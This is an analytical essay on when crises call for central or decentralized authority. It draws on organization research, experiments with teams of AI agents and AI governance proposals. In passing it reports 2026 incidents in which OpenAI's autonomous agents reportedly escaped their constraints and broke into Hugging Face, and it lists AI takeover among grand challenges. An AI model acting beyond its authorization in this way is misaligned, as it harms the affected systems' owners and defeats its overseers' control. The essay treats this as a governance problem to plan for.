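where *r* is the reliability of each measure and *c* is the correlation between them. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and fit truly has a correlation of 0.4 with performance. If *c* is 0.5, the researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.31. If organizations adapt better and *c* rises to 0.7, the observed correlation falls to 0.23. The better the adoption claim holds, the weaker the performance claim will therefore look in the data.

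Donaldson also argued that firms outgrow their structure, lose performance, and reorganize when the loss becomes serious enough. In a 1987 article on large corporations, he reported that firms whose structure matched their range of products later performed better. This is stronger evidence than a single survey because the fit came before the performance. Still, researchers can blame measurement error for almost any unfavourable result, so the theory needs tests in which its supporters say beforehand which results would count against it.

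The most relevant recent evidence on firms in a crisis is *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021), by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They used surveys of manufacturing firms in ten rich countries and of US factories. The surveys recorded how much plant managers could decide without headquarters, for example about hiring, investment and new products. In the industries that the Great Recession of 2008–2009 hit hardest, firms that had delegated more before the recession then grew faster than centralized firms.

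This contradicts the common belief that hard times always call for centralized control. But firms had chosen their own structures, and those that delegated may have differed in other ways. The study also measures how much headquarters delegates to plants, not how strongly the plants depend on one another. The recession result is compatible with the models of Alonso and colleagues and of Rantakari if most plants had little need to coordinate their decisions with other plants, because general turbulence then increases decentralization's existing advantage.

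### Who may send messages to whom

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-chosen structures by assigning a structure to each group. Around 1950, Alex Bavelas and his student Harold Leavitt did this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with groups of five people. Partitions separated the participants, who could pass written messages only through the slots the researchers left open. Each participant held a card with several symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on every card.

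Leavitt (1951) compared groups in a "wheel", where four people could write only to a fifth in the middle, with groups in a "circle", where each person could write to two neighbours. Wheel groups solved the problem with fewer messages and errors, and could reach higher speeds, but members of the circle enjoyed the work more. In the wheel, the person in the middle was usually satisfied, while the people at the edge were bored.

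The circle could have been faster than the wheel. Suppose everyone can send one message per round. In the wheel, the four outer members send their symbols to the centre in the first round, and the centre then needs four more rounds to send each of them the answer, for a total of five rounds and eight messages. A well-organized circle needs 14 messages but can finish in three rounds because several people pass on information at once. But its members have to work out who should tell whom what, and in which order, whereas the wheel has only one sensible way to do it.

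Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon tested this explanation in 1955 by giving groups time between problems to organize themselves. Groups in less restricted networks found it harder to settle on an efficient routine, but once they had one, they worked about as fast as groups in the wheel. For the cabinet, this means some of the advantage of a central authority may last only until the other bodies have learned to work together, which they could do before the crisis by practising.

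Marvin Shaw reviewed the experiments done by then in *Communication Networks* (1964). Centralized networks were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems, such as finding the common symbol. Decentralized networks were faster in all 18 comparisons on complex problems, such as arithmetic that required people to combine information and work with it. Shaw attributed this to saturation, meaning that the person in the middle had to read, work out and answer more than one person could manage. The same overload occurred in the queue formula when the centre's spare capacity ran out.

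Shaw's pattern is about as close as the older evidence comes to showing a crossing point. However, the participants were mostly students who worked for only minutes, and even the complex problems had a single right answer that nobody had reason to dispute.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can now repeat such experiments cheaply, and with longer tasks, by using AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that works through a task step by step, using tools such as web search. A researcher can run the same task hundreds of times and change only how the agents are organized.

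The largest of these experiments is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, whose current version covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method). Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: isolated agents whose answers are merely put together, agents directed by a coordinator, peers who discuss the task, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and peer discussion. All five had the same tools and instructions and about the same total budget of text.

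| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Change with a coordinator | Change with the best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% (coordinator) |
| Web search | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% (peers) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% (peers) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% (isolated agents) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% (hybrid) |

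The changes are relative to the agent working alone. In financial analysis, the coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One agent could read company filings while another looked at news and regulation and a third at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. The links between these jobs are mostly pooled. Peers did nearly as well, at 60.9 percent, so most of the gain came from dividing the work and comparing the parts, whether or not a coordinator did the comparing.

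In the planning benchmark, agents make objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one member handled the recipe, another handled the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because the recipe takes an instant to look up and everyone can see the inventory. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 percent.

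The planning result supports keeping closely linked steps together in one place, which is Thompson's rule for drawing boundaries. It is not evidence for central control, because an agent that does everything itself is not coordinating others. It has the whole task in one memory and never has to write or interpret a message. When Kim and colleagues put a coordinator over a team, the success rate in planning was 28.2 percent, lower than the 33.2 percent that peers achieved. An emergency authority would be in the coordinator's position, since no single official can run both a hospital service and a power grid.

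Kim and colleagues also tried to predict success rates from features of the model, the task and the team. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On cases held back from the fitting, R² was only 0.373. A much simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the other terms, including measures of overhead, messages and errors, added almost nothing.

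One reason may be that Kim and colleagues used the same value of each coordination measure for a given kind of team on all six benchmarks. Values that don't vary by task can't reflect that the same team needs far more messages for one task than for another, which is what a theory of interdependence is about.

Their formula picked the best structure for 87 percent of the held-back cases, compared with 20 percent for random choice. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the formula, and each benchmark can be identified by its number of tools. The formula could therefore score well by matching each benchmark with the structure that worked best on it. Predicting success rates on an entirely new benchmark proved difficult, and a new kind of crisis is more like a new benchmark than a held-back case.

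The most robust finding was that using a team stops improving results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, though there were exceptions, such as the office tasks. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably exceed that rate on more tasks. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the small differences in software repair mean little.

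### Dividing the work beforehand or during it

Kim and colleagues compared kinds of teams. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) varied how teams divide their work. Teams of up to five agents completed 20 small programming jobs. In some versions 18 of the jobs were independent, and in others most had to wait for earlier ones.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law limits what any division of labour can achieve. If a share *f* of the work can proceed in parallel, *n* workers can finish at most

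1/((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one. With five agents, the limit is 3.6 when 90 percent of the work is parallel, 1.7 at 50 percent, and 1.2 at 20 percent. Links between jobs therefore limit the gain even when coordination takes no effort at all.

When the researchers assigned the jobs beforehand, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When agents chose their own jobs, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast as one agent. Self-organized teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. Their agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work, and started jobs before the earlier jobs those depended on were done. Self-organizing had one advantage, because fast agents could take over work from slow ones. The typical delay from waiting for the slowest agent was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds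 in teams with fixed assignments.

Mieczkowski and colleagues treat assigning jobs in advance as the centralized arrangement, but nobody in those teams had to collect information or answer questions during the work. The researchers already knew which jobs depended on which. They compared having rules set centrally in advance with having no rules at all. The result is a good argument for the cabinet publishing a timetable of power cuts, but a much weaker one for an authority that decides each case as it comes up.

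A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows what happens when the plan has to change. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tests five ways of organizing a team in 300 trials. In the researchers' own design, the team keeps a shared chart of jobs and the links between them, rather like a design structure matrix that people redraw as they work. Members can propose new jobs and claim any that are ready, while a leader controls changes that affect the whole chart. The table gives average accuracy for four of the designs.

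| Task | Fixed plan | Leader assigns work | Equal peers | Adjustable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring an unfamiliar dataset | 88% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Finding faults in a program | 44% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding specified parts to a program | 40% | 23% | 27% | 40% |

The fixed plan beat equal peers when the team knew all the required parts in advance, but did far worse than they did when the team had to find out what was wrong. Contingency theory predicts this reversal, and it fits Argote's results from emergency units. Overall, the adjustable plan was the most accurate, at 79.7 percent, but its lead over equal peers, at 73.9 percent, could easily be due to chance. It more clearly saved effort, using about a third as much text as the peers did. The researchers designed both the adjustable plan and the tasks, so somebody else needs to test the result.

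### Is a mixture better than either extreme?

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 settings from fully centralized to fully decentralized, using five agents that ran on the same model. In the fully centralized setting, the whole task went to a central planner, and in the fully decentralized setting, it went to a network of peers. In the settings between them, a coordinator split the task into pieces and sent each piece to the planner or the peers at random, with a probability that depended on the setting.

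An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six tests. (One question set, MMLU-Pro, appears twice because the agents had gained their earlier experience from different material.)

| Test | All to the planner | All to the peers | Best intermediate setting | Share of pieces intended for peers in that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | almost all |
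| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro, other experience | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | all |
| MMLU-Pro, related experience | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 50% or almost none (tie) |
| Graduate-level reasoning (RBench-T) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | almost none |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | almost none |

The last column shows that this result is weak evidence about mixing. The best setting sent nearly every piece to the central planner in RBench-T and SMFR, and every piece to the peers in one version of MMLU-Pro. These settings differ from the extremes mainly in that the task was split first. Peng and colleagues warn that mixing may not have caused the gains, and they could not isolate the effect of splitting.

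The count of five out of six is also weak evidence that intermediate settings are better. Thirteen of the 15 settings lie between the extremes, so if all settings were equally good and differed only by luck, an intermediate one would still come first 87 percent of the time, or in about five of six tests. Luck is unlikely to explain the results on RBench-T and SMFR, where every intermediate setting had a higher average than both extremes. It could explain the small lead in the version of MMLU-Pro with other experience, since each setting there had only three runs. A cabinet would therefore do better to ask who will split the work and whether the pieces can be done independently than to choose a compromise because compromises have won in experiments.

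### What carries over to governments

Some of these results don't depend on what the participants want. A coordinator can read only so many messages, whether the others are students with cards or AI agents with files. Agreeing on who does what takes effort before any work begins, and splitting a sequence of closely dependent steps among several workers adds messages to every step. Governments have the same constraints, so these findings probably apply to them too, although the specific numbers don't.

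These experiments didn't test conflicting interests. Everyone in a team worked for the same score, so there was no own-unit bias, which is the main reason to put an authority above the units. *A Contingency Approach to Software Project Coordination* (Andres and Zmud, 2001) treats goal conflict as a separate influence on productivity, alongside task interdependence and the method of coordination. Aghion and colleagues studied real managers with careers to protect, but headquarters could replace them, whereas a prime minister often can't replace the head of an independent central bank during a crisis.

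An AI agent also accepts its assignment, whereas people may refuse theirs. A mayor may refuse an unelected authority's order to close schools, and nurses may ignore a transfer plan they consider unsafe. The bored members at the edge of Leavitt's wheel kept passing messages until the experiment ended, but people who feel ignored for weeks may stop reporting problems. A government therefore needs to know both whether a decision is right and whether people will carry it out, and accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure the second.

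The right measure depends on the stakes. Most of these studies compare averages, and an average treats ten small mistakes the same as one mistake ten times as large. If a power cut to an intensive care unit is much worse than a hundred badly timed cuts elsewhere, the cabinet may prefer a structure that has a slightly worse average but rarely fails badly. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, handing over smaller pieces gave more consistent results than handing over larger ones. Consistency is the right kind of measure here, but the finding comes from two or three runs per setting.

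The four emergencies last for days or weeks, but the laboratory and recession studies cover much shorter or longer periods. The laboratory teams worked for minutes, too briefly for rivalries or trust to develop, while the effects on firms in the recession took years to appear. The firms had also chosen their structure before the recession, so their growth doesn't show how decentralizing partway through a crisis would affect performance. Studies of emergency teams cover this timescale better, but few compare structures.

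A government could partly fill the gap with its own exercises. Suppose eight regions each rehearse two similar emergencies. In one, a central authority sets the power cuts and hospital transfers, and in the other, a joint group of the two bodies sets them. The organizers decide by lot which structure and which emergency come first in each region, and count the treatments lost and the answers that came too late. If the two structures were equally good, all eight regions would do better under the same one in about 0.8 percent of such trials, and at least seven would in about 7 percent, so a result of seven to one would be suggestive at best. The participants would also know that no patient can die and no newspaper will blame them, so the heads may act less selfishly than in a real crisis.

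## Judging whether AI-driven challenges are tightly coupled

The invented country's four emergencies fell in the same week by coincidence. Some researchers expect such weeks to become more common, because advanced AI could speed up work in many fields at once, including harmful work. Whether one authority should handle these emergencies depends on how the decisions affect one another and how fast problems spread from one emergency to the next.

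### Why many challenges could arrive within years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI systems able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Global research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the total thinking work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small part of the research, but once AI does about as much as humans, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

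The estimate of more than 30-fold growth a year combines three trends. As of 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and training methods were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Improvements made after training added roughly another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. The argument depends on this growth continuing at least until AI can replace human researchers.

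MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would substantially change how well the future goes. Their list includes

- AI systems that escape human control and take over
- new weapons, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms
- technologies that help a few people seize power or keep it
- early choices that fix a society's values for a very long time
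- the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space
- damage to public reasoning
- developments that nobody has thought of yet.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that institutions could keep up. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had taken place in ten years, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. People don't speed up along with technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a century of progress at the normal pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed schedules slow institutions further. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and a key meeting on a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

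This is a good argument that governments may have to make many important decisions in a short time, but a much weaker one for giving those decisions to one authority. The rules for asteroid mining, for example, may not affect the response to an engineered disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse do mention one general link, which is that they expect societies that handle one challenge well to handle others well too, because better collective reasoning helps with all of them. Decision-makers' attention would then be the most widely shared resource, and it would run out fastest if every decision went to the same few people.

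### The case for gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between new AI methods, the products that firms build with them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but people still have to change how they work, which took decades with earlier technologies. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rearranged them around production lines.

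Safety concerns slow adoption further. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and the systems have improved a great deal since, but the reasons for slow adoption have probably changed less than the amount of use.

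For catastrophic risks, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. It favours several regulators, ideally competing, over a single one. It also opposes keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because many products would then rely on the same model, and a flaw in that model would affect them all. It compares this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

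A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual, since they may be gradual only at first. The objection is logically sound because a slow start is compatible with faster change later, but it gives no date for when the effects would speed up.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. Their argument about slow adoption therefore applies to jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk from cyberattacks. A government can therefore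 prepare for fast attacks and slow job losses without deciding which general view of AI is right.

### Six tests for each pair of challenges

Four challenges are close enough to assess now: AI-run cyberattacks, biological misuse (people using AI to help cause an outbreak), job losses, and AI agents acting without authorization. They form six pairs, and a government can ask six questions about each pair.

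1. **Common cause:** Would the same development make both worse?
2. **Shared responders or suppliers:** Would both need the same people, equipment or firms?
3. **Remedies:** Would a remedy for one affect the other, for better or worse?
4. **Speed:** Would trouble pass from one to the other faster than a central authority could respond?
5. **Little slack:** Is there too little spare capacity to contain it?
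6. **Conflicting interests:** Do the people responsible for the two want different things?

The letters in the table show how strong the evidence is for each answer. D (documented) means an event or record supports the answer. P (plausible) means there is a known reason for it, but no event has shown it for this pair. C (conjectural) means it depends on assumptions about things that haven't happened.

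| Pair | Common cause | Shared responders or suppliers | Remedies | Speed | Little slack | Conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and agents | Yes, D | Yes, D | Yes, P | Yes, D | Yes, P | Yes, P |
| Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yes, P | Yes, P | Yes, P | No, P | Yes, P | Yes, P |
| Cyberattacks and job losses | Yes, P | No, P | Yes, C | No, P | No, P | No, C |
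| Biological misuse and agents | Yes, P | No, P | Yes, C | No, C | No, C | No, C |
| Biological misuse and job losses | Yes, P | No, P | No, P | No, P | No, P | No, C |
| Job losses and agents | Yes, P | No, P | Yes, P | No, P | Yes, C | Yes, P |

All 36 ratings are judgments, and someone else could reasonably rate several of them differently. Only three are documented, all for the same pair.

#### Common cause

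Every pair gets a Yes here because more capable general-purpose AI could contribute to all four challenges. But problems with a common cause can get worse at the same time without being tightly coupled, so this test can't be used to identify which pairs need joint decisions. For example, a model that writes better software may help attackers and also reduce the demand for junior programmers. The team that restores a hacked hospital still doesn't need to know how the labour ministry retrains programmers, and the ministry can choose its courses without consulting the team.

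A common cause does justify sharing information. One body could test new models and warn everyone whose problem might get worse. A common cause also makes pooled resources less useful, as it did for the two repair teams.

#### Shared responders and suppliers

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes this as the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face therefore had to deal with the intrusion before OpenAI had identified the source. The same security staff have to respond whether the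 intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped its constraints.

Testing incidents at Meta and Google in 2026 reportedly involved the same contractor, Irregular. A fault in a contractor's test setup may cause similar incidents at several clients, so they have good reason to tell one another about faults. This links companies with the same problem, but it would not connect unauthorized agents with job losses or biological misuse. A duty to notify the other clients would address the shared faults without a joint command.

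Hospitals would have to respond to both cyberattacks and biological misuse, since they are among the poorly defended targets that Narayanan and Kapoor list and would treat the victims of an outbreak. The other pairs of challenges mostly have different responders, because securing computer systems, retraining workers and tracing infections take different expertise.

#### Remedies that affect another problem

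If a developer restricts what a model can do in cybersecurity, attackers lose a tool, but people who look for weaknesses to repair may lose it too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that earlier software for finding vulnerabilities automatically was freely available and became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their general view but also warns against slowing defenders while attackers speed up.

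Restricting a whole model would affect both biology and cybersecurity. If biosecurity officials got a model withdrawn because it could help someone cause an outbreak, a hospital's security team might lose access to it at the same time. How often this happens depends on whether developers can block one use without weakening the other.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had such a side effect. From 1987 it encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for the chemicals that damage the layer, but hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Governments agreed on a correction only decades later. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the case to show what can go wrong when no authority manages the overlap between treaties.

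Requiring a person to approve an agent's important actions would also help with both job losses and unauthorized agents, because it would keep some people employed as supervisors and limit what agents can do on their own. Slowing automation to protect jobs would weaken cyber defence only if it also held back the tools defenders use, and whether it would do so is conjectural.

#### Speed

OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers seven days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so an authority that had waited to learn who was responsible would have been too late to stop it. Other incidents took longer to emerge, and nobody can refer a decision upward until they notice the incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an incident affecting RubyGems, a software distribution service, took place in May 2026, and a breach of an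 Australian government health portal took place in June, but both came to light only after the Hugging Face incident.

Authorities have more time to act before a biological attack, because an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. An outbreak can spread quickly once it begins, but it would spread from person to person, and its speed doesn't link it to cyberattacks or AI agents.

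Job losses are the slowest of the four. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay, American unemployment was below 5 percent and economic growth was about average. National figures can hide serious losses among particular groups, such as people looking for their first job, but a government would still have months to decide what to do, even in a bad year for young programmers.

#### Slack and interests

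Many hospitals and small agencies have no spare security staff, so they would still be busy with the first attack if a second came. Unauthorized agents and job losses might together reduce slack, because a firm that dismisses the people who used to do a job may have nobody to take over when it has to switch off its agents. This is still conjecture, but a regulator could check it by asking firms to run for a day without their agents.

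Interests conflict most clearly over information. A company whose agents have entered someone else's computers has a reason to finish its own investigation before telling anyone, while other possible victims want an immediate warning. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the European Union's AI Act requires less incident reporting than one might hope, and it urges regulators to interpret the reporting duty in line with its purpose so that such incidents don't go unreported. The heads of cyber defence and biosecurity may also disagree about a model that helps repair software but could also help someone cause an outbreak.

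### Who should make which decision

The four challenges are topics, and the cabinet's matrix showed that links between topics are a poor guide to who should decide. The ratings still help identify decisions that deserve a closer look. Adding up the Yes answers would be a mistake, because different tests matter for different decisions.

When the decision is whether to stop something, speed matters most, and a Yes on the speed test favours letting the people on the spot decide under a preset rule. When people or equipment must be divided, Yes answers on both shared responders and slack favour central allocation. When choosing a remedy for one problem, the government should check whether it affects the other. If it does, the two bodies should decide together, or an authority above both should decide if their interests also conflict. If a rating is conjectural, the government should collect evidence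 before moving authority.

| Decision | Relevant pair | Who should decide | Single change that would reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a network or stopping an agent | Cyberattacks and agents | People on the spot, under a preset rule | Speed becomes No, because the centre can respond in time |
| Dividing scarce security engineers | Cyberattacks and agents | A central authority | Little slack becomes No, because there are enough engineers for both |
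| Restricting a powerful model | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | An authority above both bodies | Remedies becomes No, because developers can block one use without affecting the other |
| Requiring people to supervise agents at work | Job losses and agents | An authority above both bodies | Conflicting interests becomes No, so the two bodies can decide together |
| Slowing automation to protect jobs | Cyberattacks and job losses | The labour ministry | Remedies goes from conjectural to documented, because the policy has weakened cyber defence |
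| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Biological misuse and agents | The biosecurity agency | Remedies goes from conjectural to documented, because screening has failed without rules for agents |

The first verdict is the best supported, since it rests on a documented rating and fits the earlier case of the hospital technician. The reversal would require both faster detection and a faster central decision-maker. The second verdict is weaker than it looks because most security engineers work for private firms, and a government can allocate only those it employs or hires, unless a law lets it do more.

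Whether to restrict models depends on a technical fact that may change with every new model. It also depends on how quickly the authority can act. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. If others match a model four months after its release, and the authority needs three months to restrict it, the restriction matters for one month. An authority that can't decide quickly would do better to spend its effort defending hospitals and power grids, because those defences will still be useful after others have matched the model.

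For AI agents at work, the labour ministry might want strict supervision because it preserves jobs, while the industry ministry might want as little as possible. The weaker these biases are, the weaker the case for an authority above both ministries. In the model of the power cuts, two moderately biased heads often do better without one.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, and trouble soon passes between all these problems within hours, the speed rating in every row would change to Yes. Authority over decisions to stop something would then move towards the people on the spot, because fast, linked shocks make case-by-case central control less workable. But such shocks also make it more urgent for somebody at the centre to write the rules beforehand. For example, after prices collapsed within minutes in the Flash Crash of 2010, American stock exchanges added new circuit breakers that automatically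 halt trading in a single stock.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and governments invest in resilience, slack will increase instead. Hospitals with their own trained security staff would depend less on a national authority to send them engineers. But these benefits come only after the investment, so anyone who cites them as a reason not to centralize allocation this year should be able to identify spare engineers who are already available.

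### Whether AI can help the centre keep up

AI could also change how much a central authority can handle. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI may make centralization more attractive. An old argument for local decisions, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that much useful knowledge exists only in the heads of people on the spot. AI may be able to record more of this knowledge and process far more of it in one place.

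AI may also add exceptions, but a centre whose capacity grows in proportion to its load will settle them faster. In the earlier queue example, a centre that could settle 10 decisions a day and received 9 took an average of one day per decision, including waiting time. If AI doubles both numbers, the average falls to 1/(20 − 18), or half a day.

But suppose half the time for each decision goes into preparing the case and half into discussion among officials. Even if AI prepares every case instantly, capacity can only double, to 20 decisions a day. The average time returns to a full day once 19 exceptions arrive each day. If exceptions came ten times as fast, in line with a century of progress in a decade, 90 would arrive each day and the backlog would grow by 70 a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think AI advisers could help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules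 would still limit the speed of good decisions.

The centre could let AI systems settle routine cases by themselves, which would remove this limit for those cases, but it would then have to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a chatbot that New York City introduced, apparently without adequate testing, which told businesses to break the law. They also note that much of what an organization knows is not written down, and that privacy concerns or regulation may prevent it from sharing what is written down.

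The units below the centre will have AI too. The grid operator could use it to settle more cases directly with the hospital and to write more persuasive requests for engineers. Whether AI favours the centre depends on which of these uses spreads fastest, and a government can track this in the log of referrals.

### One institution for the world or many

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues studied a related question about international governance by comparing the history of treaties and organizations in fields such as trade and the environment. They defined centralization as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues.

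Two of their considerations favour a central institution. It has more political power, as the World Trade Organization does over trade rules. It also saves effort for small countries and civil society groups, which can't afford to send experts to dozens of separate meetings.

Centralization also has two drawbacks. The first is that central institutions are slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38 percent. The later talks also aimed at a larger cut, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference. The second drawback is that a central institution has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, since the countries that lead in AI may refuse to join if the rules are strict.

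Cihon and colleagues thought the remaining two considerations, coordination and forum shopping, could count for or against centralization. Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. It can get around a deadlock, but it also lets powerful countries and companies avoid strict rules. Narayanan and Kapoor later recommended competition among regulators because they value diversity and fear single points of failure. Both papers describe much the same freedom of choice, which is harmful if the regulated companies can choose their own regulator and beneficial otherwise.

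In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that having many decision-makers work together is "a tough sell" in the United States, where decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened the government. They suspect that this makes unilateral action by the president look attractive, though they would rather repair the normal process. By their diagnosis, a country may centralize decisions because its agencies cooperate badly, even when the decisions don't require it.

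Cihon and colleagues advised monitoring separate bodies rather than immediately creating a single institution. They thought a badly designed institution would be worse than fragmentation because it could block better attempts. They suggested checking whether the bodies' rules contradict one another, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. The incidents of 2026 suggest looking first at whether regulators share information across borders. The EU's AI Act allows European regulators to share what they learn about an incident with their American counterparts. Doing so promptly would be some evidence that separate bodies can coordinate. If agent incidents in one country repeatedly come as a surprise in another, the case for an international reporting office becomes stronger. Such an office could collect reports without controlling which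 models companies may sell.

### The central bodies of 2026

On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, and public interest and religious groups.

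The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how organizations report breaches and other incidents, and suggest ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. So far, this centralizes advice and the collection of information. Under the announced mandate, the people who now decide whether to disconnect a network or screen an order will continue to do so. The Force's most valuable work could be drafting rules in advance, including one on who must warn whom about an incident involving an AI agent.

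The Force's competing aims may be a problem. The central authority in the model of the power cuts was impartial, whereas Trump wants the Force to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as protect Americans. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he argues that being first also makes the country better able to deal with the risks. Even so, an authority with this mandate may give too little weight to a safety agency that asks it to hold back an AI model. If the Force gains the right to settle such disputes, it should publish how it weighs the two aims so that the agencies know what to expect.

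The US Department of Justice set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force with a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its remit is more specific. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it will organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, keep investigations by different offices from interfering with one another, recommend priorities, and act as the department's main contact with the Force.

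Two prosecutors who pursue the same company can spoil each other's cases, so someone above them should decide which goes first. The task force may also ask offices to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. Giving notice takes little time, but if prosecutors start waiting for a reply, the notice will have become a request for approval, and cases will back up at the task force. After a few months, the department could check for this delay by comparing how long AI cases and other cases take to reach charges.

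In the United Kingdom, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This would centralize making and enforcing rules, which neither American body has the power to do. The six tests support a single regulator for decisions whose side effects reach several fields, such as restricting powerful models and supervising agents at work. They don't support giving it responsibility for helping the unemployed or screening DNA orders. The regulator would also need a way to learn what hospital and bank regulators already know about their fields. Otherwise it might write a rule for stopping agents that is safe for a bank but dangerous for a hospital where an agent manages the ventilators.
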